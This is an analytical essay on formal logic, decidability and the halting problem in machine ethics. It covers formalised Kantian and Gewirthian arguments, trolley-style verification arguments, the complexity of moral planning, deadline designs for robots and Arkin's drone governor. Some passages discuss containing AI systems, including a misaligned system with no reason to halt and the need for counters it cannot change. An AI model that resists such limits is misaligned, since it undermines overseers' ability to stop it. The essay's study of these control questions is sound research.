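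The work exposed premises that Gewirth had not stated. The step from a necessary good to a right assumes that agents ought to pursue what they regard as necessarily good, where possible. It also requires an account of what counts as interference, and a modified version of "ought implies can": if something ought to happen, it ought to be possible. Automated provers suggested some intermediate steps, and the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL now verifies the whole proof on a laptop in under a second. People took much longer to find suitable premises, which philosophers can still reject.

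Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used Nitpick to confirm that the premises are consistent. It found a model with one individual and two worlds. This rules out a contradiction in the premises, but a model with one individual can't show that the rights of two people are compatible.

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, starts from Kant's universal law test, which Kim and colleagues had already expressed in modal notation but without rules of inference. Olson supplies the rules. A maxim $M$ is a plan to do something for a purpose, and $UL(M)$ is the law that everyone with that purpose acts in that way. An agent $a$ may act on the maxim if willing both together leads to no contradiction:

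$$\mathrm{Perm}(M) \iff \Gamma,\ \mathrm{Wills}(a,UL(M)) \land \mathrm{Wills}(a,M) \nvdash \bot$$

Suppose Karli plans to get money for a trip by falsely promising Jan that she will repay it. The proof that she is not permitted to do this runs as follows.

1. Karli wills a world in which everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to get it.
2. Somebody else wants travel money too, so in that world somebody makes a false promise.
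3. People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes them falsely. In that world, then, nobody believes such promises.
4. A promise brings in money only if the other person believes it, so Karli wills that her promise does not work.
5. By acting on her maxim, she also wills that her promise does work, which is a contradiction.

Olson gives similar written proofs against murdering a rival for a job and against never helping anyone. Olson reports no tests with a prover, though Singh had tested an earlier formalisation of Kant's test in Isabelle in 2022. Olson assumes that someone has described the action properly. If Karli described the murder as destroying a collection of cells, the murder might pass Kant's test.

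A proof search can show that Karli's plan is impermissible by finding the contradiction. To show that a plan is permissible, a program has to establish that there is no contradiction, and an undecidable logic again cannot guarantee that it will get an answer. Olson adds the default that a maxim is impermissible if a program cannot prove it permissible.

That default would be awkward for a robot with a timer. Olson defines an action as obligatory for a purpose if omitting it for that purpose is impermissible. Suppose the robot considers both giving and withholding a dose for the patient's good, and runs out of time on each. Under the default, both actions are impermissible, so by definition both are also obligatory.

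### At the desk and on the ward

People can study the questions raised by Gewirth's argument and Kant's test before anyone builds a robot. If a prover runs all afternoon without an answer, the researcher can try a different logic the next day. The same delay in a robot at a bedside could harm the patient.

Benzmüller and colleagues also want to use their methods in working machines. They propose putting the formalised theory into a governor, like the one Arkin and colleagues designed for weapons, and testing offline whether it answers reasonably quickly. They argue that the data protection example already demonstrates reasoning about violations at run time. But the example names only two people and two pieces of data, and the people running it chose the questions and interpreted the time-outs.

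The 2021 paper by Bringsjord and colleagues comes closer to a decision in the field. A NATO squad has heard that terrorists are preparing an attack in an old hospital building, and wants to know whether it may destroy the building. Four reports arrive in turn:

- A high-altitude drone detects nobody inside.
- A faulty low-altitude drone reports that somebody is both inside and not inside.
- A wall-penetrating radar detects two people who seem to be assembling a weapon.
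- The low-altitude drone, now repaired, identifies the two people as civilians and the "weapon" as a car engine.

A program weighs the reports and concludes that destroying the building would not bring enough benefit to satisfy the doctrine of double effect. ShadowProver took 2.87 to 3.82 seconds to reason about each report, which is fast enough if the squad can wait that long. The scenario was a simulation, and Bringsjord and colleagues treated the other conditions of the doctrine as already settled.

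This example needed much less than the full logic, and a designer could probably have written all of it in a decidable fragment. The question was whether someone inside was planning an attack and nobody inside was a civilian. That involves only properties of one person at a time, and first-order logic restricted to such properties is decidable. The program also had to compare what the devices believed, but there were only a few devices.

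A team can also use an expressive logic while designing a robot and a less expressive one while the robot works on a ward. Designers can spend months checking whether the robot will comply with double effect in every action at every moment, which is a question that needs quantifiers. On the ward, the robot only has to decide about one action, such as whether it may give a particular dose now. Gewirth's principle could work in the same way. It says that nobody may interfere with the freedom and well-being of anyone who acts for a purpose. Its proof needs higher-order logic, but designers can turn the principle itself into a finite set of propositional rules for a ward with a known list of people, provided they also specify what counts as interference.

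### How much of double effect a finite logic can keep

If the argument from expressiveness is right, a decidable version of double effect will misstate the doctrine. The table goes through the doctrine's conditions for a case with a fixed, finite list of people, actions, effects and moments.

| Condition | In the finite version | What the finite version loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Not forbidden | a decidable deontic logic gives the answer | norms that protect people not on the list |
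| 2. Enough benefit | the program adds up a table of values | effects beyond the horizon |
| 3. Right intention | one letter stands for each listed intention | intentions about anything unlisted |
| 4. Harm not a means | the program repeats the simulation without the victim | chains of effects that the list omits |
| 5. Reluctance | missing | nothing, since the expressive version lacks it too |

So the first four conditions can still be checked in a fixed case, such as the trolley scenarios, which have three people, two tracks and a handful of positions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord note that their deletion test for condition 4 requires at least first-order logic, because a propositional letter doesn't show whom it is about. But the program can delete every statement about $P_3$ before replacing the rest with letters.

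Govindarajulu and Bringsjord themselves sketch a finite version for STRIPS planners. Each action has a list of preconditions, a list of facts it adds and a list of facts it deletes. The planner's intentions are read from its goal. Harm counts as a means to a good effect if some step in the plan has the harm as a precondition and a later step brings about the good effect.

This test is easy to compute, but its result depends on how the designer divides up the actions. If "push" is a single action that both kills $P_3$ and stops the trolley, no step has the death as a precondition, so the push passes the test. The test can also wrongly count a harm as a means when the step that requires the harm has nothing to do with the later step that does the good. The deletion test handles the push correctly even on a finite list, so these errors come from the definition of a means rather than the size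 of the logic.

Other researchers had modelled the doctrine in logic programs before 2017. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord praise one of these models, by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya, but object that propositional work is not expressive enough. They are right if the aim is to state the doctrine for all agents and all actions, but the finite version is often enough to reach a verdict on one case.

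The expressive version also only approximates the doctrine. It leaves out the agent's reluctance because reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different is hard to automate. It also cannot express that one agent knows another's action complies with the doctrine, because compliance is defined outside the logic's language. Both versions misstate the doctrine to some degree, so the decidable version's misstatement alone is not a reason to give up decidability.

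### Situations that nobody foresaw

Bringsjord has another reason for giving robots powerful logics. Rensselaer reports that he holds that no finite set of rules written in advance can anticipate every situation in war, so an autonomous robot must be able to reason more deeply when something unexpected happens.

The claim is plausible, but it does not distinguish undecidable logics from decidable ones. A robot that uses the deontic cognitive event calculus also works from a finite set of axioms and inference rules that people wrote in advance. Its rules cover unforeseen cases because they contain variables, which some decidable logics also have. For example, "No robot may fire on a medic" applies to medics the designers never imagined, and some decidable logics can express it because it mentions only one person at a time.

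Unforeseen situations often involve something the code has no word for. Briggs's robot drove through the tower of cans because nobody had told it that moving forward could knock a tower down. A stronger logic would have let the robot draw more conclusions from the facts it had, but it would not have supplied the missing fact.

Bringsjord's point is stronger when a norm relates people to one another and nobody can list them in advance. Suppose an army's code says that a robot must not treat someone as a threat if that person may be shielding a civilian. The norm relates two people inside a single "may", and either of them could be unknown to the robot. The norm can't be grounded without a list of people, and the usual restriction to one person per modal operator rules it out. The designers can replace it with a cruder norm, such as a ban on firing whenever a civilian may be nearby, and still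 guarantee that the reasoner will stop, or they can keep the original and accept that the robot's search for an answer may never end.

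## Halting-problem arguments against moral machines

A robot that reasons in an undecidable logic may search forever for a verdict. Some authors have drawn a more sweeping conclusion from the halting problem, namely that no machine can always act morally, or that some machines cannot be moral agents at all. Three different claims appear in these arguments:

- No program can answer every question in a particular logic.
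- No program can predict what every program will do.
- No program can answer every moral question correctly.

The claim about logics is true of only some deontic logics, so a designer can choose one for which it is false. The claim about prediction is a theorem about programs in general, so it holds whatever logic a machine uses. Only the claim about moral questions would show that morality is beyond computers, and it is harder to establish. For any finite list of questions, some program answers them all correctly, so an argument for this claim has to involve infinitely many questions.

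Englert and colleagues use a counting argument to show how common undecidability is. There are only countably many programs, since each is a finite text, but there are uncountably many ways to sort an infinite list of questions into yes and no, so most of these ways match no program. This gives no reason to think that morality is uncomputable. Almost all of the uncomputable ways of sorting follow no pattern that anyone could state, whereas people do manage to state moral principles.

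### Four trolleys

The main argument in the 2014 paper by Englert and colleagues is more specific. It describes four versions of the trolley problem.

1. A runaway trolley is heading for a group of children. You can switch it to another track, where it will severely injure some workers. Neither choice is absolutely right.
2. The switch points to an abandoned track, where the trolley will slow down harmlessly. A notorious villainess stands ready to turn it towards the workers, and you can stop her only by shooting her. Unknown to you, she is about to renounce evil and let the trolley pass.
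3. The villainess is now pulling the lever, but rust has jammed the switch. Shooting her would again injure her for nothing, and again you do not know this.
4. The railway has repaired the switch and is about to install an automatic controller. Its engineer is the same villainess, who says that she has reformed. She delivers the controller in person and hands over the source code.

In the fourth case, an inspector, who may be a person or a robot, has to decide whether to release the engineer and let her install the controller or keep her in custody. Releasing her is right if the software never sends a trolley onto a track closed for repairs, whatever the input. Otherwise, detaining her is right. In a further version, the engineer also promises that the software always finishes in linear time, meaning that its running time grows at most in proportion to the length of the input.

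Neither people nor machines can resolve the first three dilemmas, because either no choice is right or the agent lacks the information needed to identify the right one. In the fourth, exactly one choice is right and the robot has all the information that determines it, but Englert and colleagues prove that no program can make the right choice every time. They set no time limit on the detention, since one would only make the robot's task harder.

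This is a strict standard of rightness. Many ethicists would say that you do nothing wrong by shooting someone who is plainly trying to kill the workers, even if rust has already made her harmless. By the same reasoning, a robot that tests the software thoroughly, finds no fault and releases the engineer has acted well given its evidence. That evidence arguably includes the whole program, which settles the matter, but blaming the robot on those grounds would hold it to a standard nobody applies to human inspectors, because it would be at fault for missing any consequence of what it knows, however long the calculation.

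### The reduction step by step

The robot's task is an instance of this problem: given a program $A$, an instruction $i$ in $A$, and a number $c$ such that $A$ stops within $c \cdot n + c$ steps on every input of $n$ bits, decide whether $A$ executes $i$ on some input. For the railway, $i$ is the instruction that sends the trolley onto the closed track.

Englert and colleagues prove the problem undecidable by translating every question of whether a program $B$ halts on an input $y$ into a question of this kind.

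1. Write a program $A$ that contains both $B$ and $y$ in its own text.
2. Let $A$ accept any string of bits and count them. Call the number $n$.
3. Let $A$ carry out the first $n$ steps of $B$ on $y$.
4. If $B$ stops within those $n$ steps, $A$ executes $i$ and stops.
5. Otherwise, $A$ stops without executing $i$.

$A$ satisfies the engineer's promise, because it simulates only $n$ steps of $B$ and an efficient simulator can do this in linear time. If $B$ never stops on $y$, no input makes $A$ execute $i$. If $B$ stops after 5,000 steps, $A$ executes $i$ on every input of at least 5,000 bits. So $A$ can execute $i$ exactly when $B$ stops on $y$. A program that could always determine whether $A$ can execute $i$ would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

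The promise of linear time rules out endless loops and keeps each run short, but it does not make the robot's task manageable, because the robot has to consider every input and there are infinitely many. In the example, the software passes every test with an input shorter than 5,000 bits.

The problem is still semi-decidable, because a robot that tries one input after another will eventually find a fatal one if there is one. A robot that keeps the engineer in custody until it has an answer will never release a guilty engineer, but if testing is its only method, it will also hold an innocent one forever. If it stops testing after a while and releases her, it will sometimes free a saboteur.

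The norm in this example is simply to detain her if and only if the software is malicious. No program can always compute whether that condition holds, but the condition is a fact about software. A railway would face the same difficulty even if it only wanted to know whether the controller would ever cause a delay. The theorem establishes that no program can answer every moral question, but only because some moral questions depend on what an arbitrary program will do. It has no bearing on whether a care robot may override a patient's refusal.

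### The friend-or-foe drone and the case for a ban

Englert and colleagues adapt the example to war. In their scenario, driverless cars communicate by Bluetooth and travel in convoys, and accidents have almost disappeared. Then a radical group manipulates the control software, and whole convoys crash, killing hundreds of people. The army sends out autonomous drones that land on suspicious vehicles and inspect the program in the autopilot. A drone must use deadly force if and only if the program is malicious, and by the same theorem, no drone can always make the right choice.

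Real drones would have other ways to handle this. A drone could compare the autopilot's software with a list of approved versions, a check that always ends. A mismatch would be a good reason to stop the vehicle and look further, though it would not prove malice. A drone that fired only after finding an input that causes a crash would never attack a harmless convoy, though it would miss some dangerous ones. The army needs a perfect test of arbitrary software only because the scenario rules out these alternatives.

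Englert and colleagues conclude that autonomous weapons cannot always act morally, even when a morally acceptable choice exists, and they support a ban. The theorem alone is a weak argument for a ban because it concerns weapons that have to judge arbitrary programs, which most weapons never do, and it does not show how often such a weapon would fail.

Englert and colleagues make a stronger argument about responsibility. A soldier who breaks the laws of war faces punishment, but when an autonomous weapon breaks them, it is unclear whether the producer, the owner or anyone at all is liable. They worry that a government could deploy weapons that deliberately test the limits of the law, then misuse their theorem to excuse a massacre as a provably unavoidable malfunction. That excuse would be poor, because the theorem implies only that such a weapon must fail on some inputs. Investigators could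 still ask whether the massacre was one of those cases and why anyone had sent the weapon there.

### Machines with limited memory

Every real machine has a finite memory, which makes its halting problem decidable in principle. Suppose a controller has $M$ bits of memory, including those that record its current place in the program, and receives no input after it starts. It has at most $2^M$ possible states, and each state determines the next. If it is still running after $2^M$ steps, it must have repeated a state, so it will loop forever. A checker can therefore decide whether the program halts by running it for $2^M$ steps and checking whether it has stopped.

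A controller that receives signals while it runs may have several possible next states, but its total number of states is still finite. A checker can explore every state the controller can reach and determine whether any of them sends a trolley onto a closed track. So for any actual controller, a large enough computer could in principle determine whether the engineer is innocent.

This is practical for a device with 20 bits of memory, which has about a million states. A device with one kilobyte has about $10^{2466}$, and no computer will ever work through them. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) answer the finite-memory objection by arguing that checking one computer requires a much larger one, which would need a still larger one to check it. Their reply overstates the memory the checker needs. For a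 run without outside signals, it needs one copy of the machine and a counter of about $M$ bits, so slightly more than twice the machine's memory is enough, and the obstacle is the time the check takes.

Finite memory therefore makes the task possible, but a checker that goes through the states one by one would need an enormous amount of computation. Programmers rarely check programs this way. To show that a sorting program works, they give an argument that covers every list at once, so the size of the computer's memory hardly matters.

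Englert and colleagues also grant that their result is a worst-case one and that the difficult programs may be rare and artificial. They add that it is hard to say how rare, because there are infinitely many programs and the share of difficult ones depends heavily on how one encodes programs as text. So the theorem doesn't show that a robot inspector would often fail, but the robot's defenders can't cite a general statistic as proof that failures would be rare.

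The theorem may limit human inspectors too, though Englert and colleagues make no claim about people. If a Turing machine could simulate everything the brain does, no person can always judge the engineer's software correctly either. Any ability beyond that would help only if it let people solve halting questions, and programmers' long record of missed bugs gives no sign that they can. The theorem is therefore not a reason to prefer soldiers to machines for such decisions.

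### Asking the engineer for a proof

Englert and colleagues themselves give the best reply to the argument. They recommend that regulators approve an intelligent machine only if its producer supplies a specification of what the software must do, the software itself, and a computer-checkable proof. They also want each machine to have a registered legal custodian and tamper-proof logs of what it does.

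With such a rule, the railway only has to check the engineer's proof line by line, instead of deciding whether arbitrary software is harmless. This check always ends. If the engineer supplies no valid proof, the railway rejects the controller.

The undecidability result still means that, for any sound proof system, some harmless programs have no proof of harmlessness. If they all had one, the robot could alternate between searching for a proof and searching for a fatal input, and would eventually decide every case, which the result rules out. The railway will therefore reject some harmless controllers. An honest engineer can usually avoid this by writing the program so that it is easy to prove harmless. For example, she could make every command to the switch pass through a few lines of code that block it if the track is closed.

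The amount of labor needed for verification used to be the main practical objection to the recommendation. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years. In October 2026, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. According to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), the proofs run to 180 million lines, or nearly 1.5 million per library.

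Nobody will read proofs of that length, but a program can check them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that a proof checker is a small, verified program that rejects any invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense along the way. Likewise, the railway doesn't need to trust its engineer, a villainess, if the checker accepts her proof.

Claude's no-crash proofs cover 239 entry points in the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes and a modelled RISC-V and Linux environment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Since the inputs have a size limit, a checker could in theory try them all, but there are more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ of them. No general procedure can always determine whether a program can crash, either. Claude answered the question for these programs one at a time, after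 fixing bugs in some.

A proof about source code doesn't show that the compiler translated the code correctly, so the railway would prefer a proof about the machine code that runs. The Anthropic proofs are about machine code. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes another such proof for x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V chips but much more widely used. That proof covers the behaviour of a whole Linux process from start to finish.

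### What a valid proof can miss

A proof covers only the modelled part of a system. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* discusses a version of zlib, a compression library, that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in the proof assistant Lean. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) recounts how somebody then ran the program 105 million times. The tests found no memory errors in the application's own code, but they did find two bugs in parts the proofs didn't cover.

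A valid proof may also establish the wrong thing. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) separates three tests: whether the verifier accepts the proof, whether the proof refers to the specification, and whether the specification captures what the user wanted. If a specification defines "safe" as a condition that is always true, every program satisfies it. The villainess could submit a valid proof based on such a specification, so the railway has to write the specification itself or read hers carefully.

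*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part of verification is choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. This is manageable for the railway, because "never send a trolley onto a closed track" is easy to state precisely, but the duty to take all reasonable precautions against civilian losses is not. Proofs that accompany software therefore answer the halting-problem argument well, but somebody still has to state precisely what the machine owes people.

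### Rice's theorem

A theorem by Henry Gordon Rice extends the claim about prediction from a single instruction to every property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. For any such property, no program can read the text of any given program and always determine correctly whether that program has it.

No checker can determine, for every program, whether it will ever recommend a lethal dose. For any program $B$ and input $y$, a programmer could write a medical adviser that first runs $B$ on $y$ without showing the result and then recommends a lethal dose to everyone. This adviser recommends lethal doses if $B$ stops and never recommends anything if $B$ runs forever. A checker that worked on every program could therefore be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

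*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) similarly uses the undecidability of the halting problem to argue that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm humans. Melo and colleagues list similar results about controlling AI systems, monitoring them and checking their compliance with ethics. These results all concern arbitrary programs, but a hospital buying a medical adviser has to assess only that adviser, and can reject one that runs unknown programs before answering.

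Stenseke considers whether Rice's theorem also makes moral language undecidable, and illustrates the theorem with the set of all programs that accept at most three strings. Some programs are in the set and others are not, and membership depends only on which strings a program accepts, so no program can decide for every program whether it is in the set. By analogy, Stenseke suggests, no moral language can be decidable as long as people disagree about what moral terms mean.

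The analogy fails because Rice's theorem is about classifying programs, not about what those programs do. No program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it accepts at most three strings. But a program can easily decide whether its input is on a particular list of three strings by comparing it with each one. Likewise, two care robots might disagree about whether waking a patient for a vitamin pill is cruel, even though each always reaches an answer using its own definition of "cruel". They disagree because their definitions differ, which doesn't make either definition undecidable.

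A weaker conclusion does follow. No program can determine, for every pair of machines, whether they apply the word "cruel" the same way in all possible cases. This matters to anyone who wants to audit robots from many manufacturers, but it is again a limit on predicting what programs will do.

Stenseke presents the sceptical conclusion as one option among several. If moral terms have definite meanings that someone can encode, moral language is no harder to compute than the logic that expresses it, though Stenseke notes strong disagreement about what those meanings are. Another option follows Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use. A moral machine then does not have to compute moral truths, and people can judge it by whether it works well in practice. But anyone deploying the machine, such as a hospital, would still like to know beforehand whether it will work well, and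 Rice's theorem rules out a general method for determining this for arbitrary programs.

### Learned principles and the human shields

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, uses the halting problem to argue against moral machines that learn their principles from examples of human behaviour. Passamonti holds that a moral agent must be able to reach a new decision in every situation, and in time. The agent does this by determining whether an action has a moral property, such as being permissible, and whether it is consistent with the agent's earlier moral commitments.

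The example is a military drone that has learned three commitments: to destroy military targets, especially aircraft; to minimise collateral damage; and to respect international law. The drone has confirmed enemy aircraft at a base and is on course to strike when civilians gather near the target, apparently as human shields. The drone starts to reconsider but continues with the strike until it reaches a new decision. If its calculation never ends, it kills the civilians without having decided to. Passamonti imagines a "Moral Checking Machine" that would determine in advance whether the drone will reach a decision, and argues that the halting problem makes such a machine impossible.

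The halting problem rules out a checker that can tell, for every program, whether it will stop, but Passamonti needs to show that no checker can do this for this drone. If the drone's designers limit each deliberation to a million steps, a checker that always answers "yes, it will stop" is correct.

Even for a single fixed program, such as an emulator that runs whatever program it receives, there may be no checker that can determine for every input whether it stops. The same would be true of a drone that could write and run any code with unlimited time and memory. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* makes a similar argument about AI in general, using the theorems of Gödel and Turing to derive undecidable behaviour in any sufficiently expressive system. Any checker for such a system must fail on some inputs, but the result does not establish whether the drone would meet any of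 them.

The argument is also weakest for neural networks, the machines that Passamonti has in mind. A typical neural network performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications on each input, so it always finishes. Endless deliberation is a greater danger for machines with hand-written rules, because a theorem prover that checks whether a new action is consistent with first-order principles may run forever. Passamonti leaves open how far the conclusion applies to these machines.

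Passamonti's worry that nobody can read a network's principles is better founded. Designers may know that the drone will reach a decision within a hundredth of a second but have no idea what it will decide about human shields. That is a good reason not to arm the drone, but it is unrelated to whether the drone's program halts.

The comparison with people is also doubtful. Passamonti holds that a human operator would always decide on something, even if only to carry on. A drone that aborts the mission if it reaches no verdict within two seconds meets that standard. Passamonti could object that the timer ended the mission without the drone ever weighing the civilians' lives, but an operator who panics and carries on has not weighed them either.

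### Machines built to halt

Melo and colleagues accept that no method can verify every AI system, and they recommend building systems that can be verified. They start with a judge, a program that takes an AI system's input and output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. No verifier can determine for every AI system whether the judge would approve all its outputs, because, as in the halting problem proof, a programmer could build a system that runs the verifier on its own code and does the opposite of what the verifier predicts.

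For a neural network with inputs of $L$ bits, the question is decidable, because the network always stops and a checker can try all $2^L$ inputs. Trying every input is rarely practical. Even an eight-by-eight-pixel black-and-white image has $2^{64}$ possible versions, and checking a billion per second would take more than 580 years.

A program with loops is not always guaranteed to stop. A language model produces text until it generates an end marker, which may never appear, so the software that runs it imposes a maximum length. An agent that calls the model repeatedly needs its own limit. Melo and colleagues propose a counter for the whole system. When the counter reaches its limit, the system enters a final state it cannot leave.

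They conclude that once a system is certain to halt, its other properties become decidable too, including whether the judge would approve all its outputs. The suspect engineer's software is a counterexample. All the programs in that proof stop in linear time, yet no checker can always determine whether they ever execute the fatal instruction. For the conclusion to hold, the limit on running time has to be the same for every input. A system that always stops within a thousand steps can read at most a thousand symbols, so only finitely many inputs make a difference, and a checker can try them all. The fixed counter sets such a limit, but a guarantee of linear time doesn't, because it allows longer runs for longer inputs.

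Melo and colleagues also want engineers to build large systems from small parts they have already verified. This works for halting, since two networks that always stop will still stop when one feeds its output to the other. Other kinds of safety may not carry over so easily. For example, two robots may each give a patient a drug that is safe by itself, but the combination may be lethal. Engineers would have to prove that each way of combining the parts preserves the property they care about.

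A further proposal is to make running time costly to the system. If $R(s)$ is the reward for reaching state $s$ and $C(t)$ is a cost that grows with the time $t$, the system maximises

$$U(t,s) = R(s) - C(t)$$

After some time the penalty exceeds any possible reward, so a system that maximises $U$ has a reason to stop. But Melo and colleagues worry about systems that end up pursuing a goal other than the one their designers specified, which would have no reason to stop. A counter that the system cannot change would stop it anyway.

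The simplest design is a filter. The judge examines each output before it takes effect, and the filter replaces any output the judge rejects with an approved one. If the system and the judge always halt, every output that leaves the filter has the judge's approval. The proof is short because it assumes that the judge already exists, and writing the judge is the difficult part. Melo and colleagues acknowledge this. They also state that halting does not guarantee good behaviour and that their paper restates known theorems without adding experiments.

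The filter also needs at least one acceptable output for every input. For a weapon, not firing is usually an acceptable output. But if a trolley is heading for children and the only other track leads to workers, a strict judge would reject both choices, and the filter would have nothing to substitute.

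## Getting an answer in time, and what to do without one

A program that always stops can still stop too late. Suppose a care robot can do four things during an alarm: call a nurse, fetch oxygen, raise the bed and ask visitors to leave. Actions that help separately may do harm together, so a robot looking for the best combination must evaluate every combination. Stenseke counts 15 combinations of four actions, excluding the option of doing nothing. If the order matters, there are 64 plans: 4 with one action, 12 with two, 24 with three and 24 with all four.

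The same counting for longer lists gives these numbers:

| Actions available | Combinations | Plans, if order matters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,823 | about $7 \times 10^{32}$ |

A robot that evaluates one plan a second needs 17 minutes to check every combination of ten actions, or 114 days if the order of the actions matters. With 30 actions, it needs about 34 years even if order is irrelevant. Limiting plans to at most two of the 30 actions leaves only 465 combinations, which the robot can evaluate in less than eight minutes.

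These counts also understate how much a real robot would have to compute. Stenseke assumes an oracle that gives the moral value of any plan in a single step, whereas a real robot has to predict the consequences itself. The counts also leave out any changes that happen while the robot computes and any need to repeat an action.

### Judging a single plan

A robot may only need to know whether one given plan is permissible. Felix Lindner, Robert Mattmüller and Bernhard Nebel studied this problem for plans written in a standard planning language and found that its difficulty depends on the ethical theory.

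| Principle | What the program has to find out | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Is any action in the plan bad in itself? | polynomial time |
| Do no harm | Would leaving out some of the actions have prevented a harm? | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | Is the harm also a means to the goal, and does the good outweigh it? | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarianism | Could any other plan have ended better? | PSPACE-complete |

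Under the principle of duty, a program can go through the plan once and look up each action. This takes little computation because somebody has already decided which actions are bad.

Harm is harder to check because several actions may cause it together. Suppose a robot wets a corridor floor by spilling water on its way to the pharmacy and again on its way back. Removing either trip alone would still leave the floor wet, so a program that removes one action at a time would wrongly conclude that the robot didn't cause it. The program may have to check every set of actions it could remove, and a plan with 30 actions has over a billion such sets.

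A utilitarian check has to compare a robot's plan with every alternative, including much longer plans, so it is as hard as planning itself. Stenseke notes that many planning tasks are PSPACE-complete.

Stenseke concludes from results like these that perfect moral machines are impossible. The argument is convincing if a perfect machine must always find the best action, but most people only expect a nurse to avoid doing wrong. Stenseke anticipates this reply and answers that somebody must then justify where "good enough" begins. Hospitals already draw such lines, for example when they set a maximum dose, so designers can often meet this demand.

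### Why worst cases can mislead

A hospital's real cases may be much easier than the worst case. Stenseke points out that in many hard problems, only one feature of the input makes the running time explode. Suppose a robot has to choose the best set from 30 medicines, but only five of them interact and the values of the others add up. It can evaluate the 25 that don't interact separately and try the 31 combinations of the other five. Those 56 evaluations take less than a minute, compared with 34 years for the full search.

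Designers can measure typical running times in trials, but even a perfect record does not rule out regular missed deadlines. If a reasoner meets its deadline in all of 1,000 trials, designers can be 95 per cent confident only that it will be late in fewer than about 0.3 per cent of similar cases. A robot that makes 200 decisions a day could still be late more than once every two days on average.

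The cases also have to be similar, and hard cases may arrive when a delay does the most harm. A patient in intensive care tends to take more medicines that interact than a patient with a broken wrist. In war, an enemy who learns which situations slow a weapon down can create them on purpose.

### Designs for a deadline

Since no general result guarantees a fast answer, engineers restrict the task or decide what the system should do when time runs out. Five designs are common, and engineers often combine them.

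| Design | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small rule set, checked during operation | the machine checks every rule within a known time | no rule covers the situation |
| Finite mission plan, tested beforehand | every foreseen outcome has a next step, and the mission ends | the machine misjudges the outcome |
| Stored verdicts | the answer takes one look-up | the relevant fact is not in the table |
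| Interruptible search | an answer is ready whenever the deadline comes | a much better answer exists |
| Timer with a fallback action | the machine does something definite by the deadline | the fallback is wrong in this case |

Designers can do all the reasoning in advance and store the verdicts in a table. If a verdict depends on 20 yes-or-no facts, the table has $2^{20}$ entries, a little over a million. Each entry needs two bits to record "permitted", "forbidden" or "unsettled", so the table fits into 256 kilobytes. The designers can even compute the entries with an undecidable logic. Where they find no proof either way, they mark the entry as unsettled and choose an action for it themselves. The method becomes impractical as the number of facts grows. With 40 facts, the table needs about 275 gigabytes, and the designers have to compute about a trillion verdicts.

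An interruptible search, which computer scientists call an anytime algorithm, keeps the best answer found so far and looks for a better one while time remains, so more time never makes the answer worse. If the robot in the alarm has tried nine of its 15 combinations when the patient stops breathing, it carries out the best of the nine. But that answer may be far from the best one possible, and even methods that guarantee an answer within a certain distance of the best can leave a large gap. Stenseke imagines a dilemma in which the optimal solution has a moral value of 100 and the best approximation only 50.

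Stopping a program early and using its best result so far works for finding a better plan but not for deciding whether a plan is allowed. A plan that has passed checks against eight of ten prohibitions may still break one of the other two. The program should therefore store a plan only after it has passed every check, and it should start with a plan that people have already approved, so that it has something permissible to return even if it is interrupted immediately. A solver that minimizes the weight of violated norms can be used in the same way, provided that absolute bans are hard constraints.

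A timer is the simplest design, but the clock has to run separately from the reasoner, because a program stuck in a loop may never check the time. The limit must also leave enough time for the fallback. Suppose a robot is lifting a patient and must decide within ten seconds whether to go on. If its fallback is to lower the patient back onto the bed, which takes six seconds, the reasoner has only four. And the fallback must still be possible when the timer runs out. A drone can't rely on flying home if it has used up its battery while waiting for a verdict.

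Designers have to choose the fallback for each action in advance, because a machine that had to reason about its fallback would need another one in case that reasoning didn't finish in time.

### Arkin's governor, step by step

Arkin's ethical governor for armed drones is an example of a small rule set. The prototype handles each proposed attack as follows.

1. A program turns sensor data, maps and mission orders into short statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
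2. The governor collects the rules in force. The laws of war are in a long-term memory, which nobody can change without special two-key permission. The rules of engagement for the mission are in a separate short-term memory.
3. It evaluates every prohibition. If one applies, the drone does not fire.
4. It looks for a rule that requires an attack. If there is none, the drone does not fire.
5. It goes through the available weapons and the points from which the drone could release them, and looks for the combination that does the least damage to others.
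6. It compares this damage with the importance of the target. If the damage is too great with every weapon, the drone does not fire.

Step 4 makes the governor stricter than the rule that a robot may do whatever is provably permissible. The governor allows an attack only if a rule requires it, even when no rule forbids it.

The procedure always ends. The prototype's rules are propositional formulas, and the statements from step 1 fix the truth value of each letter, so evaluating a rule is like working out one row of a truth table. The search in step 5 ends too, as long as the designers divide the airspace into a finite number of release points.

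The designers demonstrated the governor in a simulation where a drone proposed to attack every enemy it recognized. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers attending a funeral at a cemetery inside the kill zone. The governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, and it reported which rule prohibited the attack.

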